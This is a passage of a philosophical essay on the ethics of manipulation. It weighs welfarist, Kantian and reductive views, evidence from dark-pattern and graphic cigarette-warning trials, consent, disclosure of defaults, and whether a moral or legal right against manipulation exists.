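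It also gives some reason to doubt Sunstein's hope that competition will restrain firms. The aggressive designs made people angry, but the mild ones did not, even though they more than doubled the number who accepted. Firms that use only mild designs may therefore lose few customers. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild designs. In a second study, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were among the most effective techniques.

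Sunstein's later work makes more room for such mistakes. *Back to Mill?* (Sunstein 2019) allows that an intervention can fit with a working presumption in favor of people's own choices if they lack information or have a behavioral bias, even one that nobody can identify. Allowing for unidentified biases weakens the presumption considerably, since almost anyone who dislikes a choice can suspect one behind it. In other cases, Sunstein says, the real disagreement may be a philosophical one about what makes a life good, which no experiment on choices could settle.

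### If people often choose badly

The psychologist Eldar Shafir draws a much more radical conclusion from this kind of evidence. His *Manipulated as a Way of Life* (2015) calls Mill's claim about ordinary people's knowledge absurd, given what psychologists now know. He observes that people accept being fooled by optical illusions and forgetting things, but take offense when shown inconsistencies in their choices. They may know better than anyone what they had for breakfast, but they often have poor insight into what will make them safe or happy.

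Shafir supports this with many experiments. When a South African lender sent loan offers to clients, a photograph of a smiling woman in the corner of the letter increased borrowing among men as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by 4.5 percentage points. In an American study, high school seniors who already knew what college aid they could get were nearly 25% more likely to enroll if they received help with the forms, although they could have filled them in alone.

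Some of the evidence is weaker. Shafir cites a study in which judges' favorable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero as each meal break approached, but critics have noted that the cases were not heard in random order. The loan experiment shows that men's choices were inconsistent, but not whether those who borrowed because of the photograph ended up worse off. Help with a form isn't manipulation under Sunstein's criterion, so the college study supports honest assistance at least as well as it supports manipulation.

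Shafir worries most about what happens when only well-intentioned people refrain from manipulation. In one year, he reports, the US government spent $2 million on its main nutrition education program while McDonald's spent $1.4 billion on direct advertising. He thinks officials respect people's supposed powers of deliberation while companies sell those same people dangerous products. He concludes that governments, experts and charities should be more willing to manipulate people for their own good, for example by using frightening or heart-wrenching pictures instead of statistics. He thinks this is more respectful than pretending that people choose well, just as it is kinder to give a shortsighted friend glasses than to compliment his eyesight and let him walk off a cliff.

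Glasses, however, help a person to see for himself, which is closer to informing him than to manipulating him. Shafir also sets aside the hardest problem for a welfarist, which is finding someone with the right incentives and experience. He admits that this is not trivial, but treats it as separate from whether people choose badly. In the illustration, both issues affect the result, because a low *p* helps the case for manipulation only if *q* is higher. Officials also have the same psychological weaknesses as everyone else. Shafir wants the usual checks and balances to apply, though these may work poorly on influence that people do not notice.

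The law professor Eric Posner sets a different standard for officials, arguing that government manipulation is justified in exactly the cases where government coercion would be. This has some appeal for a welfarist, who can evaluate both as ways of changing behavior, with harms and benefits. If a city may fine people for dumping waste in a river, it seems odd to forbid the city to frighten them out of dumping it.

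But manipulation and coercion have different disadvantages. Someone with unusual needs can sometimes resist a manipulative advertisement, whereas a ban still applies to her. A mildly manipulative campaign against littering might therefore be worthwhile where a prison sentence would not. On the other hand, people usually know when a law coerces them and can challenge it in court or vote against the politicians who passed it. They may never notice that an official has manipulated them, so the official's mistakes could last longer. A government might be justified in collecting a tax by force, but not in tricking people into paying it. Manipulation and coercion may often be justified in the same circumstances, but a welfarist has no reason to expect that they always will be.

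Sarah Skwire raises the opposite worry, that calling people's choices manipulated can itself be paternalistic. Suppose a woman spends $200 on a face cream after seeing a glamorous advertisement. A critic who says the company manipulated her may be assuming that no sensible person would want the cream at that price. But she may enjoy the glamour, know that the cream will not make her younger, and consider the money well spent. The critic, who knows less about her life than she does, would then be making the mistake that Mill warned about.

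This is a serious problem for anyone who infers manipulation from a choice that looks foolish, but less serious for someone who looks at the method. Luguri and Strahilevitz did not have to decide which participants wanted the data protection plan, because they could measure the design's effect by comparing the groups. Bhargava and his colleagues did judge people's choices, but only where one plan was financially worse whatever happened. If the woman regrets the purchase once she knows how the advertisement worked, a critic who agrees with her is not overruling her. Her regret isn't decisive, though, because people also regret purchases that involved no manipulation.

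### Manipulation that harms nobody

The usual counterexample to the welfarist objection is manipulation that makes nobody worse off but still seems wrong. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's fear of looking poor in front of his brother. The customer buys a car that suits him perfectly and would have bought the same one at the same price after an honest conversation. He never finds out what the salesman did and enjoys the car for years. In the formula, *q* equals *p* and *D* is zero, so the manipulation has no effect on his welfare. Many people would still think the salesman had wronged him.

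A welfarist can reply that we should judge the salesman by a rule. People who decide case by case whether manipulation would be harmless will often get it wrong, especially when they stand to gain. Everyone may therefore do better if salesmen accept a rule against manipulating customers, and this salesman broke it. That is a reason to discourage him, but it hardly explains why this customer in particular has a complaint. If the customer learned the truth, he would probably object to what the salesman did to him, not to the risk that similar conduct poses to other people. The welfarist also has to explain why anyone should follow the rule when breaking it is certain to do no harm.

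Another reply is that the case involves harms the description leaves out. The salesman may become more willing to manipulate customers whom the car doesn't suit. The customer has learned to worry more about his brother's opinion, and he has missed a chance to practice thinking about an expensive purchase. Baron ties good reflection to the decision maker's own goals, so for him this kind of loss might matter even when one purchase turns out well. These harms are realistic, and people may have them in mind when they condemn the salesman even after hearing that no harm resulted. But one can change the example to remove them. The salesman could be retiring that afternoon, and the customer could forget the conversation by the evening. Most people would probably disapprove just as strongly.

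A welfarist can also reject the intuition. If the norm against manipulation is a heuristic, we should expect people to feel its force even in the rare cases where it serves no purpose. They learned to disapprove of manipulation from ordinary examples, most of them harmful, and the feeling persists when someone stipulates that there was no harm. This explanation fits Sunstein's account well and doesn't require any hidden harms. However, someone who objects to manipulation on grounds of dignity can accept that people learned the norm this way and say they were learning to notice disrespect, so the origin of the feeling doesn't settle which of them is right.

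Rejecting the intuition also makes it awkward for welfarists to count resentment. People resent manipulation largely because they think the manipulator has wronged them. If they are mistaken whenever the manipulation does no other harm, a welfarist has some reason to talk them out of their resentment, which would lower *D* and make more manipulation acceptable. She may still leave the resentment alone because it helps deter manipulators who do real damage, but then she would be encouraging the customer to feel wronged by the salesman while privately believing that the salesman had not wronged him.

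## Manipulation that benefits the person manipulated

Suppose Sunstein's all-knowing, benevolent manipulator gets a smoker to quit by playing on his vanity. The man lives ten years longer and never learns that anyone influenced him. Welfarists should approve, since this manipulator is neither ignorant nor selfish. Kantians still object that the smoker could not have agreed to a plan that worked only because he didn't know about it, and that someone else decided his judgment was not worth consulting.

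A Kantian can admit that the smoker is better off. If she thinks manipulation is only pro tanto wrong, she can also admit that the manipulator acted rightly on balance. But she can't easily say that the manipulator should have tried honest persuasion first, because he already knew whether it would work. It is reasonable to demand this of ordinary people, because a wife or a doctor who assumes that argument is hopeless may well be mistaken.

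To apply their verdict to a real case, welfarists have to show that the influence helps the people it reaches, and helps them more than honest information would have. Kantians have to show that it bypasses those people's judgment, since frightening someone for her own good is not always an insult, and then say how much good would outweigh the wrong. Graphic cigarette warnings are a useful case for both because researchers have tested them in randomized trials.

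### Pictures on cigarette packs

By 2021 more than 120 countries required cigarette packs to carry pictures of what smoking does to people. The US Congress required them in 2009, but tobacco companies sued. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the nine images the Food and Drug Administration had proposed, calling them "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion" and to "browbeat consumers into quitting". The court came close to calling the images manipulative, but the lawsuits were about whether the government may make companies print such pictures and did not settle whether the pictures wrong smokers.

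The court also said the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that the pictures reduce smoking. There was little evidence about behavior at the time. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants, but only one had measured whether people smoked less.

*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger trial, with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. Participants brought roughly a week's supply of cigarettes to each weekly visit, and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half of the smokers, chosen at random, got a text warning on the side of the pack, like those already on American packs. The other half got a warning with a picture, covering the top half of the front and back. The table shows the results after four weeks.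 The last four rows give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Text only | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit for at least a day | 34% | 40% |
| Had not smoked for the past 7 days | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Fear caused by the warning | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Thinking about the warning | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Thinking about the harms of smoking | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking | 3.4 | 3.4 |

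The difference in quit attempts is about one extra attempt for every 17 smokers. This effect is modest, but a label costs little and reaches nearly everyone who smokes. However, the smokers reported their own attempts, and people who volunteer for such a trial may be unusually interested in quitting. The picture warnings were also larger and more prominent than the text warnings, which may explain part of the difference.

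A longer trial, reported by Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, was less encouraging. It recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months they bought cigarettes in ordinary American packs, blank packs or packs with Australian warning pictures of conditions such as gangrene and throat cancer. Those who got the pictures thought about quitting more often and enjoyed their cigarettes less, but they did not smoke less or quit more. At the end, 5.5% of them had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs. Only 16 people in the whole trial had quit, so it could not rule out an effect as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found. The welfarist can still point to a short-term benefit, but it may not last.

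She also needs a comparison with honest information that is presented more effectively than in a small text on the side of a pack. In a two-week trial with 356 smokers, *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels* compared such texts with large picture warnings and with leaflets inside the pack that described the benefits of quitting and gave tips. Smokers who got only the leaflets reported noticing and reading them more often than the control group reported noticing and reading its small warnings. The trial showed that frightening pictures are not the only way to get smokers to read something, but it did not show that leaflets get people to quit.

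### Fear, thought and belief

Sunstein judges whether the warnings are manipulative by what people understand after seeing them, not by the pictures alone. The pictures are certainly meant to produce a visceral reaction, but if many smokers then understand the risks better, he sees a good argument that the warnings don't manipulate them.

In the trial by Brewer and colleagues, the picture warnings made smokers more afraid and made them think more, but did not change how likely they thought smoking was to harm them. *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the same smokers and traced the extra quit attempts to attention, unpleasant feelings, conversations, and thinking about the warning and the harms of smoking. None of the effect came through changes in perceived risk. A later meta-analysis, described in the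 UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Pictures on cigarette warning labels can help smokers kick the habit*, also found no effect on beliefs about risk.

A smaller trial gives more support to the idea that the pictures inform people. In *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015) gave 293 smokers their usual brand of cigarettes for four weeks, labelled with text warnings, pictures and text, or pictures and a longer text. The pictures made people feel worse about smoking. Those who felt worse looked at the warnings more closely and found them more credible, and in turn saw smoking as riskier and had stronger intentions to quit. Smokers with picture warnings also remembered more of what the warnings said. On this evidence, the court was wrong to treat emotion as wholly separate from information.

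The two trials may not conflict. Pictures could raise some smokers' estimate of the risk by worrying them and lower other smokers' estimate by annoying them, leaving the average unchanged. But both analyses of how the warnings worked are weak because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but not the feelings or thoughts that followed. Evans and colleagues also measured bad feelings and close reading at the same visit, so their data can't show which came first. Perhaps people already uneasy about smoking both felt worse and read more.

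None of this looks like bypassing in the strict sense, since smokers who saw the pictures thought about them more, but it is harder to say what that thinking contributed. Smokers may already know that cigarettes are dangerous, in which case the picture reminds them as they reach for one. It would then resemble a reminder to pay a bill, which nobody calls manipulative even though the recipient already knows she owes the money. Or the picture may make smoking unpleasant, as Skinner's students made it unpleasant for him to stand at the front of the room, and the thinking may make little difference. Brewer and colleagues found that smokers tried harder to avoid the picture warnings, and that this avoidance was associated with more quit attempts. A smoker who hides the picture isn't studying it, though she may be hiding it because she takes it seriously.

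It also matters whether the fear is excessive. Smoking kills about 480,000 people a year in the United States, according to Evans and colleagues, and the smokers who saw pictures in the larger trial rated their fear at only 2.4 out of 5. By Noggle's 1996 standard, officials are not manipulating smokers if they think smokers should be at least that worried. The warnings therefore seem at most mildly manipulative, and much easier for a Kantian to accept than the man's appeal to the smoker's vanity.

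Sunstein offers two defenses of the warnings in case they don't improve understanding. The first is that they save lives that plain facts would not. The second, which appeals to autonomy, is that smokers underestimate the dangers, he suggests, and vivid pictures correct this bias. But correcting the bias would improve smokers' understanding, so the second defense assumes the improvement it was supposed to do without. The unchanged risk estimates also count against it. The first defense doesn't depend on what smokers believe, but it does require the warnings to keep working for longer than four weeks.

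### Asking to be manipulated

Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to help him stop drinking by any technique she can think of, and adds, "Manipulation is very much on the table." Sunstein regards this as System 2 asking for help against System 1. He quotes Wilkinson's view that manipulation is at least consistent with a person's autonomy if he has consented to it in the right way. A welfarist can also approve, since the husband has judged that he will be better off. On another view, manipulation by definition lacks consent, so the wife would not be manipulating him at all, but in either case he has little to complain about.

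The traditional model for such requests is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he ordered later. Sunstein leaves open whether this was a request for manipulation, and the ropes look more like force. Ulysses also knew exactly what his crew would do and when they would stop, whereas the alcoholic has given his wife open-ended permission. If she flatters him into an evening walk past the bar, he is getting what he asked for. But if she tells him that their daughter never wants to see him again, she has probably gone beyond what he meant to permit, even though he allowed "any technique".

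The husband may also change his mind. If he tells her on Friday night to stop manipulating him, she has to decide whether he has reconsidered or is only giving in to the craving. Ulysses settled that question in advance by telling his crew to ignore any later order to untie him. She can reasonably stick to her husband's original request if he is shaking and has his coat on, but she should probably stop if he says the same thing calmly over breakfast.

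Cigarette warnings raise a different difficulty, because the government has not asked individual smokers for permission. Sunstein allows officials to infer consent from the circumstances, but he thinks a less reliable inference justifies less. According to Evans and colleagues, most smokers want to quit or wish they had never started. A given smoker would therefore probably welcome some help, though someone can want to quit without wanting to be manipulated into it. Every smoker also sees the same picture on the pack, including those who know the risks and have decided to keep smoking.

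### Telling people about the influence

Sunstein holds that manipulation should usually be open even when it is justified, except when it targets kidnappers or others who threaten serious harm. A welfarist would also make an exception for people whose addiction is about to kill them, if the method that could save them works only in secret. Some manipulation stops working once it is disclosed, such as a parent's promise that Santa Claus will bring a toy giraffe to a good child. Cigarette warnings can work openly, since anyone can see them, and regulators usually invite public comment before requiring them.

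Sunstein does not think disclosure is enough, because a cinema audience that knows about subliminal advertisements still can't weigh them. Viewers could leave, and someone who stays out of curiosity has arguably consented. But most came to see the film and should not have to miss it to keep control of what they buy afterward, so disclosure is enough only if people can make use of it.

Critics of default rules often worry that defaults work only because people don't notice them, and that people who knew about a default would resist it or even reject it on purpose, as Rea describes in an article for Carnegie Mellon University.

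Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with advance directives, in which people record the medical treatment they want if they become too ill to say. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, had already found that defaults affect these choices. In the new experiment, participants completed a hypothetical directive with one set of answers already ticked. The ticked answers favored comfort for some participants and, for others, prolonging life as much as possible, even if that meant more pain. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form. The rest learned afterward and could then revise their answers. According to Hagmann's slides for a 2014 talk, also titled *Warning*, the disclosure mentioned both versions so that nobody would take the ticked answers for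 advice. Despite the disclosure, the defaults influenced what people chose.

This is good news for officials who want to be honest, because they can no longer assume that disclosing a default would make it useless. The finding is less reassuring about the people who disclosed the default and watched it work. The default did participants no harm if they had no firm preference and were content with either answer. But if they had a firm preference and the ticked boxes moved them anyway, they were in much the same position as the cinema audience, despite the disclosure. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The directives were also imaginary, and people might resist a default more strongly when their own last weeks depended on it.

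### What the public accepts

Surveys address a separate question, whether people mind such influence. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, tested whether people find nudges more acceptable when they work through conscious thought than when they work below awareness. This distinction resembles the one between engaging System 2 and relying on System 1, so the results bear on whether Sunstein's criterion matches what ordinary people care about.

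Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked people in three countries about government interventions that steer choices without forcing anyone. Most participants accepted them, but a substantial share did not and would have preferred the government just to provide information, even if that worked less well. Some refused to make the choice the government was promoting, although they would have made it without the intervention.

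That last group matters to a welfarist because their resentment leads to worse decisions as well as the usual bad feeling. If a worker leaves a good retirement plan because she resents being automatically enrolled, the government's attempt to help has harmed her. So for welfarists, public attitudes are part of the evidence about consequences.

Surveys are less useful to a Kantian. They may help officials guess what people would consent to, but if 80% of people would accept an influence, that isn't consent from the other 20%. People can also be wrong about what affects them. *And How Would That Make You Feel?* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2020) distinguishes a nudge's actual effect on autonomy from the effect people expect, and an opinion poll measures only the second. People who had grown used to manipulation might stop objecting to it, but that wouldn't make it respectful.

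### A majority's vote

A legislature might vote to use manipulation to discourage smoking or to get more people to join the army. Sunstein denies that such a vote answers the objections, because they come from individuals who do not want others to manipulate them. He says a majority's wish to manipulate them is "no defense". If a parliament approved subliminal advertising, a viewer could still object to it for the same reason.

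The vote could count as collective consent, with citizens asking the government to protect them from their own impulses as the alcoholic asks his wife. But a smoker who voted against the program never asked for protection, as the alcoholic did. Yet people must pay taxes and obey speed limits they voted against, so defenders of the program might ask why manipulation should be different.

A plausible answer is that a fine doesn't change the opinions of people who opposed the law. A driver fined for speeding can still think the limit is stupid and campaign to raise it. Manipulation may change the opinions that would lead her to campaign. A government that could manipulate citizens into supporting its program could later cite the majority it had created as its authority to continue. This danger is serious when the goal is political loyalty but slight when the goal is to reduce smoking, since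 a smoker disgusted by the pictures on cigarette packs can still vote to remove them.

Sunstein thinks a vote strengthens the case for modestly manipulative campaigns, such as ones against texting while driving. This seems right, because politicians who pass such a measure have to defend it in public, which makes hidden motives and careless mistakes somewhat less likely. A vote therefore does more to answer the welfarist objection to manipulation than the Kantian one.

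### When some influence is unavoidable

Another argument for nudges doesn't depend on the consent of the people nudged. Defenders argue that since people's choices will be influenced anyway, it can't be manipulative to choose the influence deliberately. For example, a surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, she has to give one first. Similarly, a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level.

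Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. Just as the door is closing, he deliberately bumps a rival for the job onto the platform, which will make the rival late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Similarly, the fact that unplanned influences are everywhere doesn't by itself justify planning one.

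The example refutes the general excuse but doesn't show that every deliberate choice among unavoidable influences is wrong. Suppose Jones sees that the next lurch of the train will throw him against somebody, and leans toward a sturdy teenager instead of a woman with her arm in a sling. He has chosen whom to bump, and he was right to. A surgeon who knows the research on framing is in a similar position, because she knows the probable effect of whatever she says first. She can use this knowledge to get the answer she wants, or give both figures and check that the patient has understood them.

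The argument's force depends on the objection it has to meet. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer describes a nudge as a feature of someone's surroundings that enables her tendency to decide by a particular mental shortcut. A randomly arranged cafeteria counter could do that just as a planned one could. The argument therefore has some force against the objection that nudges make people reason less well, since a diner may lose nothing when a planned counter replaces a random one. But it doesn't answer the objection that the manager is treating the diner's judgment as something to get around, because that objection never applied to the random counter.

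It gives little help with cigarette packs, because a pack has to look like something but doesn't have to show a gangrenous foot. Sunstein instead suggests that the government may "meet fire with fire", because tobacco companies' advertising showed happy, attractive smokers, though he recognizes that some people will say two wrongs don't make a right. Those people could ask the government to remove the companies' branding and add no pictures of its own. Strong and colleagues report that seven countries, including Australia and France, have banned branding on packs, though these countries generally require large warning pictures as well. In their trial, smokers enjoyed their cigarettes less when the packs had the pictures, but blank packs made no difference. Removing only the branding would avoid the charge of manipulation, but it might also have less effect on smokers.

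## Whether manipulation is wrong in itself, and whether there is a right against it

The objections from autonomy, dignity and welfare each explain some cases better than others. A loss of autonomy explains Cordelia's complaint against Johannes, but not why a failed guilt trip can be insulting. The welfarist objection applies well to the banks' overdraft letters, but barely to a salesman who manipulates a man into buying the car he would have bought anyway. So manipulation probably wrongs people in several ways, and few manipulators wrong their victims in all of them.

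It is less clear that any of these wrongs is unique to manipulation. Sunstein gives a Kantian and a welfarist reason why manipulation is wrong, but thinks both apply equally to lies and paternalistic coercion. Some philosophers go further and deny that manipulation is wrong in itself.

### The interrogator and the bomb

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Irving and Tonya new roles to show how wrong manipulation might be. Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and wants to keep its location secret until it explodes. Irving is the FBI interrogator who has to find the bomb. Suppose he gets her to tell him where it is by playing on her resentment of her group's leader.

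If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving should not manipulate Tonya even if the bomb will otherwise kill hundreds of people. Few philosophers accept this view, which resembles Kant's notorious position on lying. Most people would let Irving manipulate her, but they could still disagree about whether he has any moral reason not to.

If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, Irving has a moral reason not to manipulate her, and he should honestly offer her a shorter sentence instead if that would work as quickly. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong and her plan defeats the presumption against it, he has no moral reason to prefer the offer.

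The encyclopedia mentions two possible justifications for Irving's manipulation of Tonya, the lives it saves and her evil purpose. To separate them, suppose he manipulates her brother instead, who has done nothing wrong but knows where she rents a garage and refuses to discuss his family. This would save the same lives, yet Irving would probably owe the brother an apology afterward, while it would be odd to apologize to Tonya. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024, unpublished manuscript) distinguishes between outweighed and forfeited claims. When one person breaks a promise to another in order to save lives, the stakes outweigh the other person's claim, but the claim remains in force. Someone who forfeits a claim no longer has it in that situation. The brother's claim not to be manipulated seems to be outweighed, while Tonya may have forfeited hers.

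Marcia Baron's combined view allows both verdicts. She holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, but that some circumstances defeat it completely, as when actors play on an audience's emotions or athletes misdirect their opponents. Otherwise, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong. A poker player who bluffs therefore does nothing wrong, while Irving wrongs the brother but is justified. This seems more plausible than any of the simpler views, because it can treat the poker player and the brother's interrogator differently. But it assumes that there is a presumption against manipulation, and it needs to explain what defeats that presumption, which might be consent in games and forfeiture in Tonya's case.

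### Gibert's reductive view

Sophie Gibert denies that there is a right against manipulation. The extract from her paper "The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation" (2023) in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023) opens with what she calls the Reasoning View, which holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the victim's practical reasoning. Gibert thinks this view picks out the wrong cases and rests on a mistake about autonomy.

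Gibert's argument uses cases in which someone makes another person reason worse without doing much harm or infringing any other right. Parmer describes several of them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices will make him willing to pay more for a sweater. A negotiator flatters the other negotiator. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish risks. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because the witness is a charismatic family man. Gibert judges that none of these people does anything even pro tanto wrong. If she is right, making someone's reasoning worse is not enough to wrong him.

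Gibert then changes the case so that the negotiator digs up sensitive information about the man to make him too ashamed to bargain well, which she considers wrong. The man's reasoning gets worse in both versions, so something else must explain the difference, most obviously his privacy. She concludes that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. She calls this the Reductive View because it reduces the wrong of manipulating someone to the wrong of infringing those other rights.

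One could object that people who enter a negotiation or a game give up their right not to be manipulated there. Gibert replies that the man in the second negotiation would then have no complaint. To avoid this result, we would have to say that he gave up only his right against manipulation that infringes none of his other rights. She finds it mysterious that entering a negotiation would have such a selective effect.

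Parmer finds nothing mysterious in this. If you let someone into your house and he breaks down a door, you can complain about the damage but not about trespass. Likewise, the negotiator can complain that his opponent invaded his privacy, but not that she manipulated him. A general presumption can survive such exceptions. Knocking people out, for example, is wrong by default even though boxers may do it in the ring.

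This reply seems right for games but less convincing for the saleswoman. Parmer would treat sales like business negotiation, but a man shopping for a suit hasn't obviously agreed to compete with anyone. If competitive conventions don't excuse the saleswoman, either she wrongs him slightly or Gibert is right about her.

Parmer also questions whether Gibert's cases are as innocent as she supposes. Football officials penalize unsportsmanlike conduct, American judges may exclude relevant evidence that would mislead a jury, and some writers on negotiation condemn doing someone a small favor so that he feels indebted when the bargaining starts. These examples are a reason not to rely too heavily on Gibert's intuitions. But a league may ban taunting to keep the game pleasant to watch, so a penalty doesn't show that the taunted player has been wronged.

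A harder problem for Gibert is to identify which right is infringed in each case of wrongful manipulation. In one case she discusses, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have and would need one that forbids misleading Tom but permits others to manipulate him. He adds that people constantly complain about manipulation as such, so Gibert must explain why they are so often mistaken about what wronged them.

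The right not to be misled seems less arbitrary to me than Parmer suggests, since many people would accept it before hearing of this debate. The father in Nebraska is a harder case for Gibert, because he says nothing false and might not be misleading his child about anything. Gibert could deny that his guilt trip is wrong or propose a right against undue emotional pressure. But the second answer comes close to reintroducing a right against manipulation.

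In "Manipulation and Practical Agency" (2025), Massimo Renzo criticizes Gibert's view. His idea that manipulators turn people's own agency against them suggests what her view leaves out. A rival who stole Sue's love letter before Tom could read it would keep him away from Sue, as Molly does, but only Molly gets him to stay away through a conclusion he draws himself. If using Tom's judgment against him is a separate wrong, a list of his other rights will not cover it.

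Gibert could point out that the saleswoman also relies on her customer's judgment, because he compares the prices himself. Renzo would have to say that she wrongs him, if only a little. That isn't absurd, since a customer who learned why he had seen the suits first might feel slightly cheated. The disagreement is therefore about whether such small complaints are justified, and examples like this are unlikely to settle it.

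### Whether most manipulation is harmless

Shlomo Cohen challenges the presumption on different grounds. In his 2025 book, he argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems so only because people think of the most extreme examples. He sees no sharp boundary around manipulation, so he counts many mild influences as manipulative, including the non-rational ones people use to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers these influences so important to human relations that it is implausible to regard manipulation as bad at its core.

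In his description of an ordinary morning, a parent gets a small girl out of her pajamas by telling her that dressing faster than the parent will prove she is "truly a grown up". The parent then texts a colleague about running late, and makes the delay sound more dramatic than it was because the colleague is quick to feel disrespected. Few people would want to live among parents and colleagues who never did such things.

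The usual objection is that Cohen has widened the concept. People who call an influence manipulative are normally criticizing it, so a definition that covers every tactful remark no longer captures what they mean. According to the encyclopedia, even with a neutral definition we would still have to explain why the bad cases are bad.

Cohen's own arguments lend the objection some support. Cohen rejects the definition of manipulation as bypassing reason partly because it would include smiling at a clerk, which he considers too routine and accepted to count in normal circumstances. But much of the tact that social life depends on is just as routine and accepted. If that is why the smile doesn't count, much of the harmless manipulation he needs for his moral argument may not count either.

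In the text to the colleague, the sender exaggerates the facts and tailors the message to the colleague's particular sensitivities. This is not perfectly innocent, since most people would prefer a plain apology if it worked as well. Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only when the person manipulated would endorse the process. The colleague might well endorse a little exaggeration that spares her feelings, which would explain why the text is acceptable even if there is a presumption against manipulation.

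How often manipulation is acceptable may also be a poor guide to whether it needs an excuse. Even if most lies were small and kind, such as praise for a disappointing dinner, lying might still need an excuse. The kind lies might be common just because good excuses for them are common. Cohen has shown that a great deal of manipulation does no wrong on balance, but that is compatible with Baron's view.

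### Mistakes and the feeling of violation

Robert Noggle derives the badness of manipulation from his definition of it. In his 2025 book, he defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he holds that it is bad because the mistake is bad. This account usefully connects the identification question with the evaluation question. It also explains why some manipulation is worse than other manipulation. Leading Othello to think his wife unfaithful, for example, is much worse than leading a shopper to overrate a sweater.

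But people who discover they were manipulated often feel violated, and they don't usually feel that way about their own mistakes. Of the two investors who lost their savings on the same worthless shares, the one who misread a report may be furious with herself, while the one whose broker lied to her has a complaint against him. If manipulation were bad only because the victim ends up mistaken, their situations should seem much more alike.

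Noggle could answer that it matters who causes a bad thing. A broken leg is bad however it happens, but if an attacker broke it, the victim has also been assaulted. Similarly, the broker deliberately did something bad to his client, which is enough to explain her sense of violation.

That answer works when the mistake is bad for the victim. It works less well for the smoker who quits because a benevolent manipulator played on his vanity. He may have given too much weight to his looks, but this mistake added ten years to his life. If he feels violated when he finds out, it is hard to believe that the feeling is about the quality of his reasoning. Cohen raises a related doubt, that mistakes may not be bad in the right way. A slip in arithmetic fails to meet a standard, but it isn't a moral failure, so we need to know why causing someone to make a mistake would wrong them.

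An idea from Noggle's earlier 1996 article explains the feeling better. Noggle observes that the word "manipulation" suggests treating the victim as an object or machine. The smoker can object to that treatment whether or not it did him good. But then the objection from dignity explains why he feels violated, and the mistake is only the means of treating him that way.

### A moral right with two foundations

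Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that it is time to recognize a moral right against manipulation, and he doesn't think people have to settle their philosophical differences first. In his earlier article on manipulation as theft, he says that Kantians and welfarists should both be prepared to endorse the right, on very different grounds. Kantians would base it on agency, dignity and autonomy, and welfarists on what people know about their own lives.

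The two sides agree only in part, because a right means something different to each. For a Kantian, the smoker has a claim against his manipulator however well things turn out. A welfarist says that people have a right not to be manipulated in order to protect a rule that usually makes lives go better. She would want an exception wherever someone could reliably identify informed and benevolent manipulators. The two would therefore agree about the overdraft letters but disagree about the smoker, and perhaps about attempts that fail.

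Gibert would not accept a separate right against manipulation. She could still use the phrase "right against manipulation" as shorthand for a set of other rights, such as those against being misled or having one's privacy invaded. The difference might not matter for most practical purposes, because the worst cases of manipulation usually infringe at least one of these rights.

### Why the law might start with the worst cases

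Turning the moral right into a legal one is much harder. Sunstein sees serious risks of vagueness and overbreadth. A law is vague if people can't tell what it forbids. Suppose a statute prohibited any influence that did not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A shop assistant would not know whether she could compliment a customer on the coat he was trying on, and two judges might disagree.

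A precisely defined law can still be overbroad, meaning that it forbids things it should leave alone. A ban on every influence that people don't notice would be fairly precise, but it would also prohibit slow music in restaurants. A general ban on manipulation could also cover campaign advertisements and family arguments. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein says that manipulation as such is exceptionally difficult to regulate in a society that values free markets and free expression. He thinks the case for a legal response grows stronger as manipulators become more self-interested and more successful at bypassing deliberation.

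He would therefore begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices, including some that may not count as fraud or deception. His examples are hidden terms and automatic enrollment in programs that take people's money and time. A company may, for example, state every fee truthfully on the ninth page of a contract and still rely on customers not to read that far.

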